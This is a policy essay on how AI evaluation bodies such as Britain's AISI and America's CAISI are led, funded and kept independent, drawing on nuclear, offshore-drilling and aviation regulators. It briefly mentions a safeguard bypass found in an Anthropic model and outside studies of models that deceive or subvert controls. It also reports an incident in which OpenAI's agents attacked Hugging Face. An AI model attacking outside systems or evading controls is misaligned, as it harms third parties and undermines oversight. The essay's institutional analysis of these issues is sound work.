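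Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, followed Ilott as interim director. In August 2026 UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that the new director would be Henry de Zoete, who had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute. Burnham had abolished the parent department a month earlier, but there is little reason to connect the two events, because AISI had started looking for a director before the department was abolished.

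The abolition did change who is above the director. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and dealings with AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and Raconteur says the institute itself moved there. AISI and the prime minister can now reach each other more directly.

AISI's director shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who runs the science while the director handles policy, security and operations. This could protect findings a little, since a minister who wanted to suppress one might face objections from two people, but both work for the same employer. The protection would be much stronger if the chief research officer answered to an independent authority for the accuracy of what AISI publishes.

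### Who has led CAISSI

The director of CAISI has less security still, because no statute sets out the centre's duties or gives its director a term. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the post in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

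Someone worried about industry capture might also have objected to Burns, since a former employee could go easy on his old company. But that was a reason not to hire him, or to keep him away from tests of Anthropic's models. If he lost the job because Anthropic was out of favour, his successor had an incentive to be hard on the company, or at least to avoid being seen defending it, and unfairness to one company serves the public no better than leniency toward all of them.

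Chris Fall, who had worked in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over in the same month and resigned about three months later. Financial Express reported in August that the Commerce Department had confirmed his departure without giving a reason, so his resignation does not prove he was pressured. But while he was in charge, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and the centre stopped publishing test reports.

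Arvind Raman then became acting director. He already led NIST, the institute to which the centre belongs, so he now supervises himself. A tester who thinks the director of CAISSI is withholding a finding would normally go to the head of NIST, but Raman holds both posts. An acting director is also easy to replace, and anyone who hopes to become the permanent director has an extra reason to please whoever makes the appointment.

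The plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House came in October. CNA adds that Trump had that month made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating the government's work on AI. The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials who described the request wanted to remain anonymous so that current staff wouldn't suffer for it. They may have been too cautious, but their caution suggests that people who know the centre think its staff have something to fear.

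### Two offices under one president

CAISI's reporting to both the commerce secretary and the White House doesn't amount to dual reporting, because the president controls both. He can replace Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross if any of them refuses to keep a finding quiet. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes this harder to fix, because Congress can no longer create a second executive agency like the old FTC, whose commissioners the president couldn't fire at will, to receive the findings.

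Informality weakens the arrangement further. Inspectors general have deadlines for reporting to Congress, and anyone can check whether they have met them, but an informal request sets no deadline. It may also be unclear which office should have received a warning, so each could later say that the other should have acted.

Britain has had a similar arrangement. In August 2025 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she would answer to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI. This gave AISI a way to reach the prime minister if the secretary ignored a warning. But AISI still had no one independent of the prime minister to turn to, because the prime minister appoints the secretary and can dismiss him.

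People who favour moving the American centre closer to the White House can cite the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026, when the centre was further away, to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but the evaluations apparently had little effect on what the government did.

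Being closer would also help the centre give urgent warnings. If it finds that a model can break into hospital networks, it should be able to tell the national cyber director within the hour.

The argument that closeness would bring more money is weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A president who cares about the centre can ask for a bigger budget, but Congress has to grant it. Transformer reports that when members of a House committee tried to add money for the centre in June, they were limited by a $20 million ceiling set by the House appropriations committee. A centre that kept Congress better informed might find it easier to get that ceiling raised.

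Closeness also changes who hears about a problem. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which called for secrecy and left decisions to the executive. He thought this pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the centre's findings could reach the president faster but Congress and the public more slowly.

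An official of the centre could work in the White House and still send Congress a dated copy of every serious finding. But only a statute could oblige the centre to keep doing this after a finding embarrassed the president. Such a statute would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both Houses to override a veto.

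## Separating evaluation from promotion and enforcement

The head of an evaluation body could have a fixed term and nobody to fear, and still publish soft reports because the body has conflicting goals. If the same staff help companies sell AI abroad and look for faults in it, the companies hardly need to pressure the head. Governments have faced this problem in other dangerous industries and have often responded by splitting the institution.

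### Four jobs

Suppose a town has an old bridge, and the tourist office wants coaches to use it. An engineer measures the bridge and finds it would start to crack at 30 tonnes. The councillors want a wide margin, so they set a limit of 15 tonnes, and a police officer turns back a coach that weighs 18. The tourist office promotes an industry, the engineer measures its risks, the councillors decide what risk is acceptable, and the officer enforces their decision.

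The engineer's measurements alone don't determine whether the limit should be 15 tonnes. A poorer town might accept 20 because it needs the visitors more. If she worked for the tourist office, she might feel some pressure to test the bridge on a mild day. If she also set the limit, she might adjust her figures to support the one she thought right, and the councillors couldn't separate her findings from her preferences.

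An AI evaluator can likewise report that an attack gets past a model's safeguards once in 200 attempts, but no test can show whether that is too often. The table shows roughly who does each job for the most advanced models.

| Job | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting AI | Commerce Department, including CAISSI | Business department and Cabinet Office | DG Connect, including the AI Office |
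| Measuring risks | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office |
| Deciding what risk is acceptable | White House and commerce secretary, case by case | Ministers | Legislators in the AI Act, with details left to the Commission |
| Enforcing the decision | Commerce Department, through export controls | Nobody | AI Office |

### Regulators that also promoted

The US Atomic Energy Commission did all four jobs for nuclear power. From 1954 the law required it both to encourage companies to build reactors and to license those reactors as safe. In 1970 and 1971 small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. The commission was by then licensing much larger reactors than before, and it adopted interim standards that some engineers at its own laboratories thought too lax. Their doubts became public in hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a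 year.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave research and promotion to a new energy agency, and licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC could be tough on the industry. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

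Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, which reported that October that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The NRC had taken over the old commission's regulatory staff, who seem to have kept their old habits. The operators at Three Mile Island had cut off emergency cooling too early. Operators at an Ohio plant of similar design had made the same mistake in 1977, though without serious damage. NRC staff had looked into it, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island how to avoid it.

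The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. The national commission on the disaster concluded in January 2011 that revenue from leases, worth billions of dollars a year, had given the service an incentive to promote drilling since its creation in 1982. But the commission also found that safety staff lacked the money and training to keep up with deep-water drilling. The service's rules didn't require the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the explosion.

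Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, divided the service into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau, and completed the split in October 2011. The commission had wanted a safety agency whose head had a fixed term and some independence from the department's politics. Instead, the leasing and safety bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight. The safety bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the disaster.

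Some of those weaknesses had little to do with conflicts of interest. A review board within the department had counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf in 2010, and dividing an agency doesn't add inspectors.

Japan went further in separating nuclear regulation from promotion. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had belonged to the economy ministry, which wanted more nuclear power. After the March 2011 tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, parliament set up its own inquiry under the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the inquiry called the accident man-made and found that the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its electricity. Regulators had also told operators that they didn't need to prepare for a long power cut,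 and then asked them to write the justification.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry and led by five commissioners whose appointments need parliament's consent. The authority wrote stricter rules in 2013 and made every operator apply again under them. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because an active fault might run beneath it.

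That refusal is better evidence of independence than either American split produced, although we can't attribute it entirely to the change of ministry, because the stricter rules and a frightened public arrived at the same time. Kurokawa's inquiry had warned that "changing the names of institutions will not solve the problems", and the economy ministry did keep some influence. In 2022 its officials met the authority's staff privately several times about letting reactors run for more than 60 years, before the commissioners had discussed the idea. The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one.

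### Investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents, resembles an AI evaluator more closely than the nuclear regulators do. It finds out what went wrong and recommends changes, but can't order anybody to make them. When it opened in 1967, it was part of the Transportation Department, which supplied its money and offices. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes aircraft safety rules and which the board often had to criticise. Until 1996, the FAA also had a duty to promote air travel.

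In June 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost its cargo door over Ontario but landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board found the cause and recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The head of the FAA agreed to let the manufacturer advise airlines to modify the door, so the FAA issued no legal order. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

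Congress passed a law at the end of 1974 that removed the board from the department. The law states that no agency can properly investigate accidents unless it is "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. It also required the transportation secretary to respond to each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

Independence alone wouldn't have saved the passengers near Paris, because the board had already found the fault and reported it. The duty to reply might have done more, since the FAA would have had to defend a private agreement in writing. But the FAA can reply without fixing the problem. In December 1996, after a fuel tank exploded on a jumbo jet off New York, the board urged the FAA to make airlines keep flammable vapour out of their tanks. The FAA didn't require this until 2008.

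The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned that these companies may be defending lawsuits over the same crash. The board limits this risk by having only its own staff do the analysis. An AI evaluator could likewise let a developer's engineers explain how a model works but not help write the conclusions.

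### AI bodies inside promoting ministries

Judged by these cases, the AI evaluators are badly placed. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact and also has to assess "the state of international AI competition", according to MeriTalk. Japan's AI institute belongs to an agency of the economy ministry, as Araujo and colleagues record. Japan had earlier removed its nuclear regulator from that same ministry.

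When Burnham broke up AISI's parent department, he separated the institute from most of the work of promoting AI, apparently without meaning to. But AI policy moved to the Cabinet Office with the institute, and the prime minister, who wants growth from AI, still oversees both the promoters and the testers. The offshore safety bureau had the same problem when it reported to the same assistant secretary as the officials selling the leases.

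### Two Anthropic models in June 2026

The Commerce Department houses CAISSI, promotes American AI abroad and enforces export controls. In June 2026 it used the controls against two American models.

On 2 June Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The following week, officials including Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* adds that some officials thought the order had given CAISI's work to a new group. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged the administration to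 preserve the centre.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, AISI and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

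Then researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify flaws in software. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about this. At 5.21pm on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

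Anthropic later said that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and CEPA reports that the White House called the ban "a last resort". Three days after the ban, Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything on the public record was secondhand, much of it from people with a stake in the dispute. One report, based on a single source, suggested that officials' real worry was a group linked to China getting access to Mythos.

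Evaluators exist to settle disputes like this one, and the department that sent the letter had one, CAISI. Yet Transformer describes CAISI as only "peripherally involved". Accounts differ on how much work it could do at the time. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, repeats reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period, while the other two accounts describe it as still testing models internally.

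The centre did have some part in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that their department had treated as a threat to national security. But the only source for this is Anthropic, the company being tested, because the government had stopped the centre from publishing.

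A department that combines these jobs can be lenient in one case and severe in another without having to produce a measurement to justify either. The earlier disasters would lead us to expect a department to be too lenient with an industry it promotes, but in June the Commerce Department was severe. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Ball's complaint that the ban undercut the government's own programme for exporting AI. A critic in CyberScoop pointed out that the same bureau was permissive about selling advanced AI chips to China.

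Nobody had decided in advance what risk was acceptable. Ball wrote that not even the administration seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval. CAISSI could have reported how often Amazon's technique worked and how much it helped an attacker, but without a threshold it couldn't have said whether Fable passed. The terms on which the ban ended were loose too. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for its models, and Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence back "should circumstances change".

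The enforcement power was also poorly suited to the order. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in every country but relied partly on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had treated remote access to software as outside export controls. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

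Rasser concludes that creating an evaluator and giving someone the authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress should solve both. He would not let any restriction continue without an independently validated finding. Even a weaker rule could have changed what happened in June. For example, the law could have required Lutnick to get a written finding from CAISSI within three days of restricting a model, and to publish a summary of it with his reasons. He could still have kept the ban, but he would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than models already on sale, or why he was restricting it anyway.

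### Whether the evaluator should also regulate

The historical cases support taking promotion away from a safety body far more clearly than they support separating its testers from its enforcers. The NRC and Japan's authority both assess risks and enforce the rules. Of the four, only the NTSB leaves enforcement entirely to others.

The main argument for keeping an AI evaluator out of enforcement is that developers will show it more. A company might let AISI's researchers attack an unfinished model because they can help fix it and can't fine the company. If the same researchers could ban the model, the company's lawyers would want to join the calls. Araujo and colleagues add that staying out of regulation has spared the institutes a lot of bureaucracy and political trouble, so they can stay small and move quickly.

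We can test the argument about access with invented figures. Suppose a developer gains $2 million from having outsiders find its model's faults, but there is a 10% chance that they find one that would make a regulator delay the release, which would cost the developer $50 million. If the evaluator is also the regulator, the developer's expected cost is $5 million, so it expects to lose $3 million by cooperating and will refuse. If the evaluator can't regulate and keeps its findings confidential, the developer gains $2 million and will hand over the model.

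But if the evaluator must pass every serious fault to a separate regulator that always acts, the developer again loses $3 million. Separating the two bodies secures access only to the extent that findings don't lead to action. A duty to report to an independent authority could discourage developers from granting access for the same reason. A fine of more than $3 million for refusing a test would secure access in every case, whether or not the evaluator was also the regulator.

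Voluntary access may already depend on the threat of tougher enforcement. Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' place in government probably helped them negotiate with companies, which could expect such enforcement if they didn't cooperate. If that is right, evaluators benefit from powers that another body might use, and a government that promised never to regulate would weaken the evaluators' bargaining position.

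The difference between the British and American centres also suggests that staying out of regulation is not enough. Neither can regulate, but Transformer found that documents published with recent OpenAI and Anthropic models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. AISI is also much better funded and, by Transformer's count, has more than three times the staff. Companies may cooperate with whichever body finds the most faults, as the developers who spoke to CFG claimed to do.

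The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows that an evaluator can have a right of access without the power to punish. Its investigators can enter crash sites and demand records, but they can't fine an airline, and US law bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages. A similar law for AI could require developers to hand over models for testing and stop customers from using the evaluator's report to sue. It should probably still let regulators act on the report, because otherwise any faults the developer chose not to fix would remain.

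The case for putting both jobs in one body rests largely on the shortage of people who can test an advanced model well. A regulator without any of them may write rules that are easy to cheat or impossible to meet. Ball doubts that the American government could write a good safety standard soon, partly because it lacks technical staff. Araujo and colleagues accept that a single agency might write more technically sound rules, and that outside experts would find it easier to contribute. They also expect its rules to be more "in tune with the needs of industry", which people worried about regulatory capture might see as a drawback.

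The EU's AI Office is the main example of combining evaluation with enforcement. Its testers can immediately share their findings with enforcement colleagues, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Because the office can legally demand access to models, it depends less on developers' goodwill than AISI does. It has not enforced the rules on advanced models for long enough to show whether developers hide more from it. Araujo and colleagues point out that a research-only institute may also hesitate to share what it knows with one inside a regulator. A developer that trusts AISI with an unreleased model may not want the results to reach the AI Office.

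The AI Office also promotes AI, and the nuclear cases suggest this combination is the more worrying one. If the Commission moved the office's innovation work elsewhere, the office would look rather like Japan's nuclear authority.

AISI can't be joined to a regulator for the most advanced models because Britain doesn't have one, though the Commons committee wants one. If Parliament created one, ministers would have to choose between giving it its own testers and letting it use AISI's. Suppose the country has 60 people who can do the work. Two teams of 30 could check each other, but each might be too small to keep up with new models. One team of 60 would be stronger, but the regulator would depend on it for nearly everything it knew about the models. The regulator could reduce that dependence by placing a few of its staff in AISI to see how the testers reached their results.

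## Staff who serve two institutions

A regulator's employee who spends two years inside AISI will be with the testers every day and may come to think like them, but the regulator will still decide whether she gets promoted. The American armed forces have long sent officers to work for one institution while another controlled their careers, and for decades ambitious officers tried to avoid these postings.

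### Joint duty in the armed forces

An officer on joint duty works for an organisation that the services share, such as the US Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer. She still belongs to her own service, which decides her promotion. Before 1986, the services gave their most talented officers key jobs within the service and promoted them from there, according to *Military Personnel* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. An officer on joint duty therefore spent years with less chance than her rivals to impress the people who could promote her.

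The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 left promotions to the military services but attached conditions. Officers had to complete a joint posting to become a general or admiral, unless the defence secretary granted a waiver. Below that rank, each service was supposed to promote officers with joint experience, as a group, at least as often as their peers. Officers on the Joint Staff and trained "joint specialists" were compared with officers at their own service's headquarters, while others in joint posts were compared with their service as a whole. So if the Navy promoted 60 of 100 eligible commanders at its headquarters, it was supposed to promote at least 12 of 20 on the Joint Staff.

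A military service can defend any single refusal to promote an officer as a judgement of merit, but a low promotion rate for a whole group is harder to justify. The service can meet the target by sending better officers to joint posts or by promoting the same officers more generously. Congress hoped services would send better officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986*, but both methods remove the penalty for taking a joint post.

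GAO counted how often the services met these targets. Each group in the table consists of officers from one service who were considered for promotion to the same rank in the same year.

| Officers | Compared with | Groups that met the target, 1988–94 | Groups that met the target, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Joint Staff | Their service's headquarters | 43 of 68 (63%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Joint specialists | Their service's headquarters | 26 of 52 (50%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
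| In other joint posts | Their whole service | 41 of 82 (50%) | 60 of 84 (71%) |

The averages don't show that the Navy missed its target for promoting officers in other joint posts to captain in all 14 years, or that the Army met its equivalent target only twice. The share of new generals and admirals with joint experience rose from 51% in 1995 to 80% in 1999, but in 2001 the department still used waivers for one in four of these promotions.

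Defence officials told GAO that the targets had also made them selective about naming joint specialists, because the law then required the services to promote those specialists at a high rate. About 2,700 qualified officers didn't have the title, while specialists filled only 331 of the 808 joint posts that the department had marked as critical. Many officers also didn't want the title, because they feared it would bring repeated joint postings and keep them away from their own service for too long.

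The department had tried to loosen the rules almost from the start. GAO's *Department of Defense Joint Officer Personnel Policies* (1988) records that Congress rejected the department's proposals to redefine the promotion targets and shorten joint postings. In December 2001, Congress did lower the promotion target for specialists for three years.

These figures show that officers still worried about their own service's opinion 16 years after Congress told the services not to penalise them. It seems safe to assume that a seconded official will stay loyal to whoever controls her next promotion. The figures can't prove that the Act caused the improvement, and they don't show whether officers on joint duty gave more impartial advice.

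The direction of a secondment therefore matters. Suppose a parliamentary committee needs a specialist to read AISI's test logs. If it borrows one from AISI, she will be checking the work of people who may soon decide her promotion. She will be in much the same position as the Chancellery official who ran Austria's data protection commission. If the committee instead hires its own specialist and posts her to AISI for a year, she can learn how the tests work while her career still depends on the committee.

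Promotion targets wouldn't work for so few people. Suppose 30% of eligible officials are promoted each year, and AISI has four of them on secondment. Even if their managers treat them fairly, there is a 24% chance that none of the four is promoted. An evaluator would do better to protect each person separately, by having the host institution write her appraisal and sit on the panel that considers her promotion.

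America's intelligence agencies have a civilian version of this arrangement. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress concluded that the agencies shared too little information, and in 2004 it passed a law requiring the new director of national intelligence to encourage postings between them. Since the late 2000s, civilians have generally had to serve outside their home agency, usually for at least a year, before they could reach the senior ranks. They keep their place at the home agency during the posting. In 2012 Congress's auditors found that the programme still lacked clear goals and ways of measuring progress, so it is hard to say how much effect it has had.

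A similar rule could make AISI's best people want to work for the independent authority, because they would need the experience to become AISI's director. They might still go easy on AISI while working for the authority, so the authority should have them explain tests, not judge whether AISI had hidden one.

### One person in two posts

In a *dual office*, one person does two jobs at once, whereas an official on joint duty does one at a time. In the best-known American case, which began in 2010, a single general or admiral leads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Cyber Command, which carries out military operations on computer networks.

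Suppose the NSA is secretly reading messages on an enemy server that Cyber Command wants to disable. A shared head can weigh the value of the intelligence against the value of the attack and decide in minutes. The two organisations can also share staff and equipment without negotiating over every request. People who want separate heads reply that the joint job is too big for one person, and that a shared head may favour one organisation. Separate heads would each have to argue their case to the defence secretary, who would then learn of the conflict.

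An outside panel advised President Obama to separate the posts in 2013, but he kept them together. Congress later barred the Pentagon from splitting them until it could certify that Cyber Command would remain effective, and a 2022 review also favoured keeping them together. When President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, he removed the head of both organisations at once. This may be the most serious drawback of a dual office for a body that needs protection from a president.

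Jade Leung also holds two posts, one at AISI and one as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer cites this as one of AISI's close links to government, and describes AISI as more influential than its American counterpart.

Leung's two posts conflict when one of AISI's findings contradicts her advice to the prime minister. Suppose an adviser has told the prime minister to welcome a new model, and the institute then discovers that the model helps people break into hospital networks. She now has a reason to hope the fault is minor, and some power over how the institute describes it. Somebody without a second post should sign off findings that touch on Leung's advice, even though nothing suggests that she has ever softened one. AISI's chief research officer could do this. A prime minister who sacks an adviser should also have no say over whether she keeps her job at the institute.

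Arvind Raman's two posts, at NIST and CAISSI, have less to recommend them, because they don't connect the centre to anyone new.

### Inspectors inside the company

Some inspectors work inside the company they inspect, and a few are on its payroll. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. These employees used to report to FAA staff, but from 2009 Boeing picked and managed its own, under the FAA's supervision. By the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 of them.

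The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more work on certification and pilot training. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of the employees acting for the FAA had agreed to this. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered the software, and 346 people died. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

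Boeing could apply that pressure through its power over these employees' careers. But the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so making every engineer a government employee would not have been enough. In December 2020 Congress required FAA approval for the people large manufacturers choose for this work, and made it illegal to interfere with them.

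The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, takes the opposite approach. Inspectors work full-time at each nuclear power plant, but the NRC hires and pays them, bans them from owning shares in the industry, and generally moves them after seven years at most. It also sends in other inspectors from time to time, partly to check that the full-time inspectors haven't become too friendly with the plant's staff.

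Even so, in March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. The NRC had planned to order an inspection by the end of 2001, but its managers agreed to wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that they had been trying to save the owner money. Keeping resident inspectors independent of a plant doesn't ensure that their managers are independent of it too.

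AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises in 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to "embed" independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the evaluators should be able to observe training and talk to staff. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so a consultant who upset Anthropic might cost Accenture business unrelated to safety. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI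 industry's call for independent reviews* adds that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, but says that those it has worked with control their own conclusions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Because its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, Goodfire is more of a contractor than an inspector.

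Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This resembles an internal auditor reporting to a board, although the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

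In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and none has access to Slack, where employees talk to each other. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

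Those employees also have their careers to consider. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the company accused them of sharing sensitive information without following proper procedures, including with an outside review group. They said they had acted within their duties. Whoever is right, an employee who remembers the dismissals may be reluctant to tell an embedded evaluator anything that isn't on an approved list.

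An earlier investigation shows why time on site matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who studied the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had only six days at the company. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Four months is better than six days, but neither Apollo nor Transluce can be expected to report before 2027.

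The table compares who has power over each kind of inspector.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who picks the person | Who decides whether she stays or returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing employee acting for the FAA, 2009–2020 | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing |
| Resident nuclear inspector | NRC | NRC | NRC |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Faculty, with Anthropic's money | Anthropic chose the firm | Anthropic |
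| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI must agree |

I worry less about the last column for one six-week visit than I would for a career, but Transluce hopes for a longer visit in 2027.

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to keep the company happy, even if it takes no money. Bak-Coleman (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. He also argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", since a gap in the rules doesn't show that anybody used it.

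Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators were discussing a ban on evaluators working inside two AI companies at once. The ban would protect trade secrets, but it could deepen evaluators' dependence on the companies, because an evaluator that can work at only one has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

### Officials who later join the industry

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Mint reports that many took a pay cut to join. Some will presumably return to those companies. They might go easy on a future employer, but they might also get a better job by showing how good they are at finding faults.

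Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) tested both ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had enforced the law more aggressively. Their cases recovered a larger share of investors' losses and more often led to criminal proceedings or named the chief executive. But in the Washington office, the researchers found some signs of leniency.

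In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners also granted more patents to other firms they might have hoped to join. Later inventors cited these patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality.

The difference may come from who can see the work. A lawyer who wins a big case impresses other law firms, while few people besides the applicant notice when a patent examiner makes a generous decision. An AI tester does both kinds of work. Developers will want to hire her if she publishes a clever attack under her own name, but if she stops a test a week early, only the developer benefits and nobody else is likely to find out. Naming authors and having a second person read the test logs would therefore both help.

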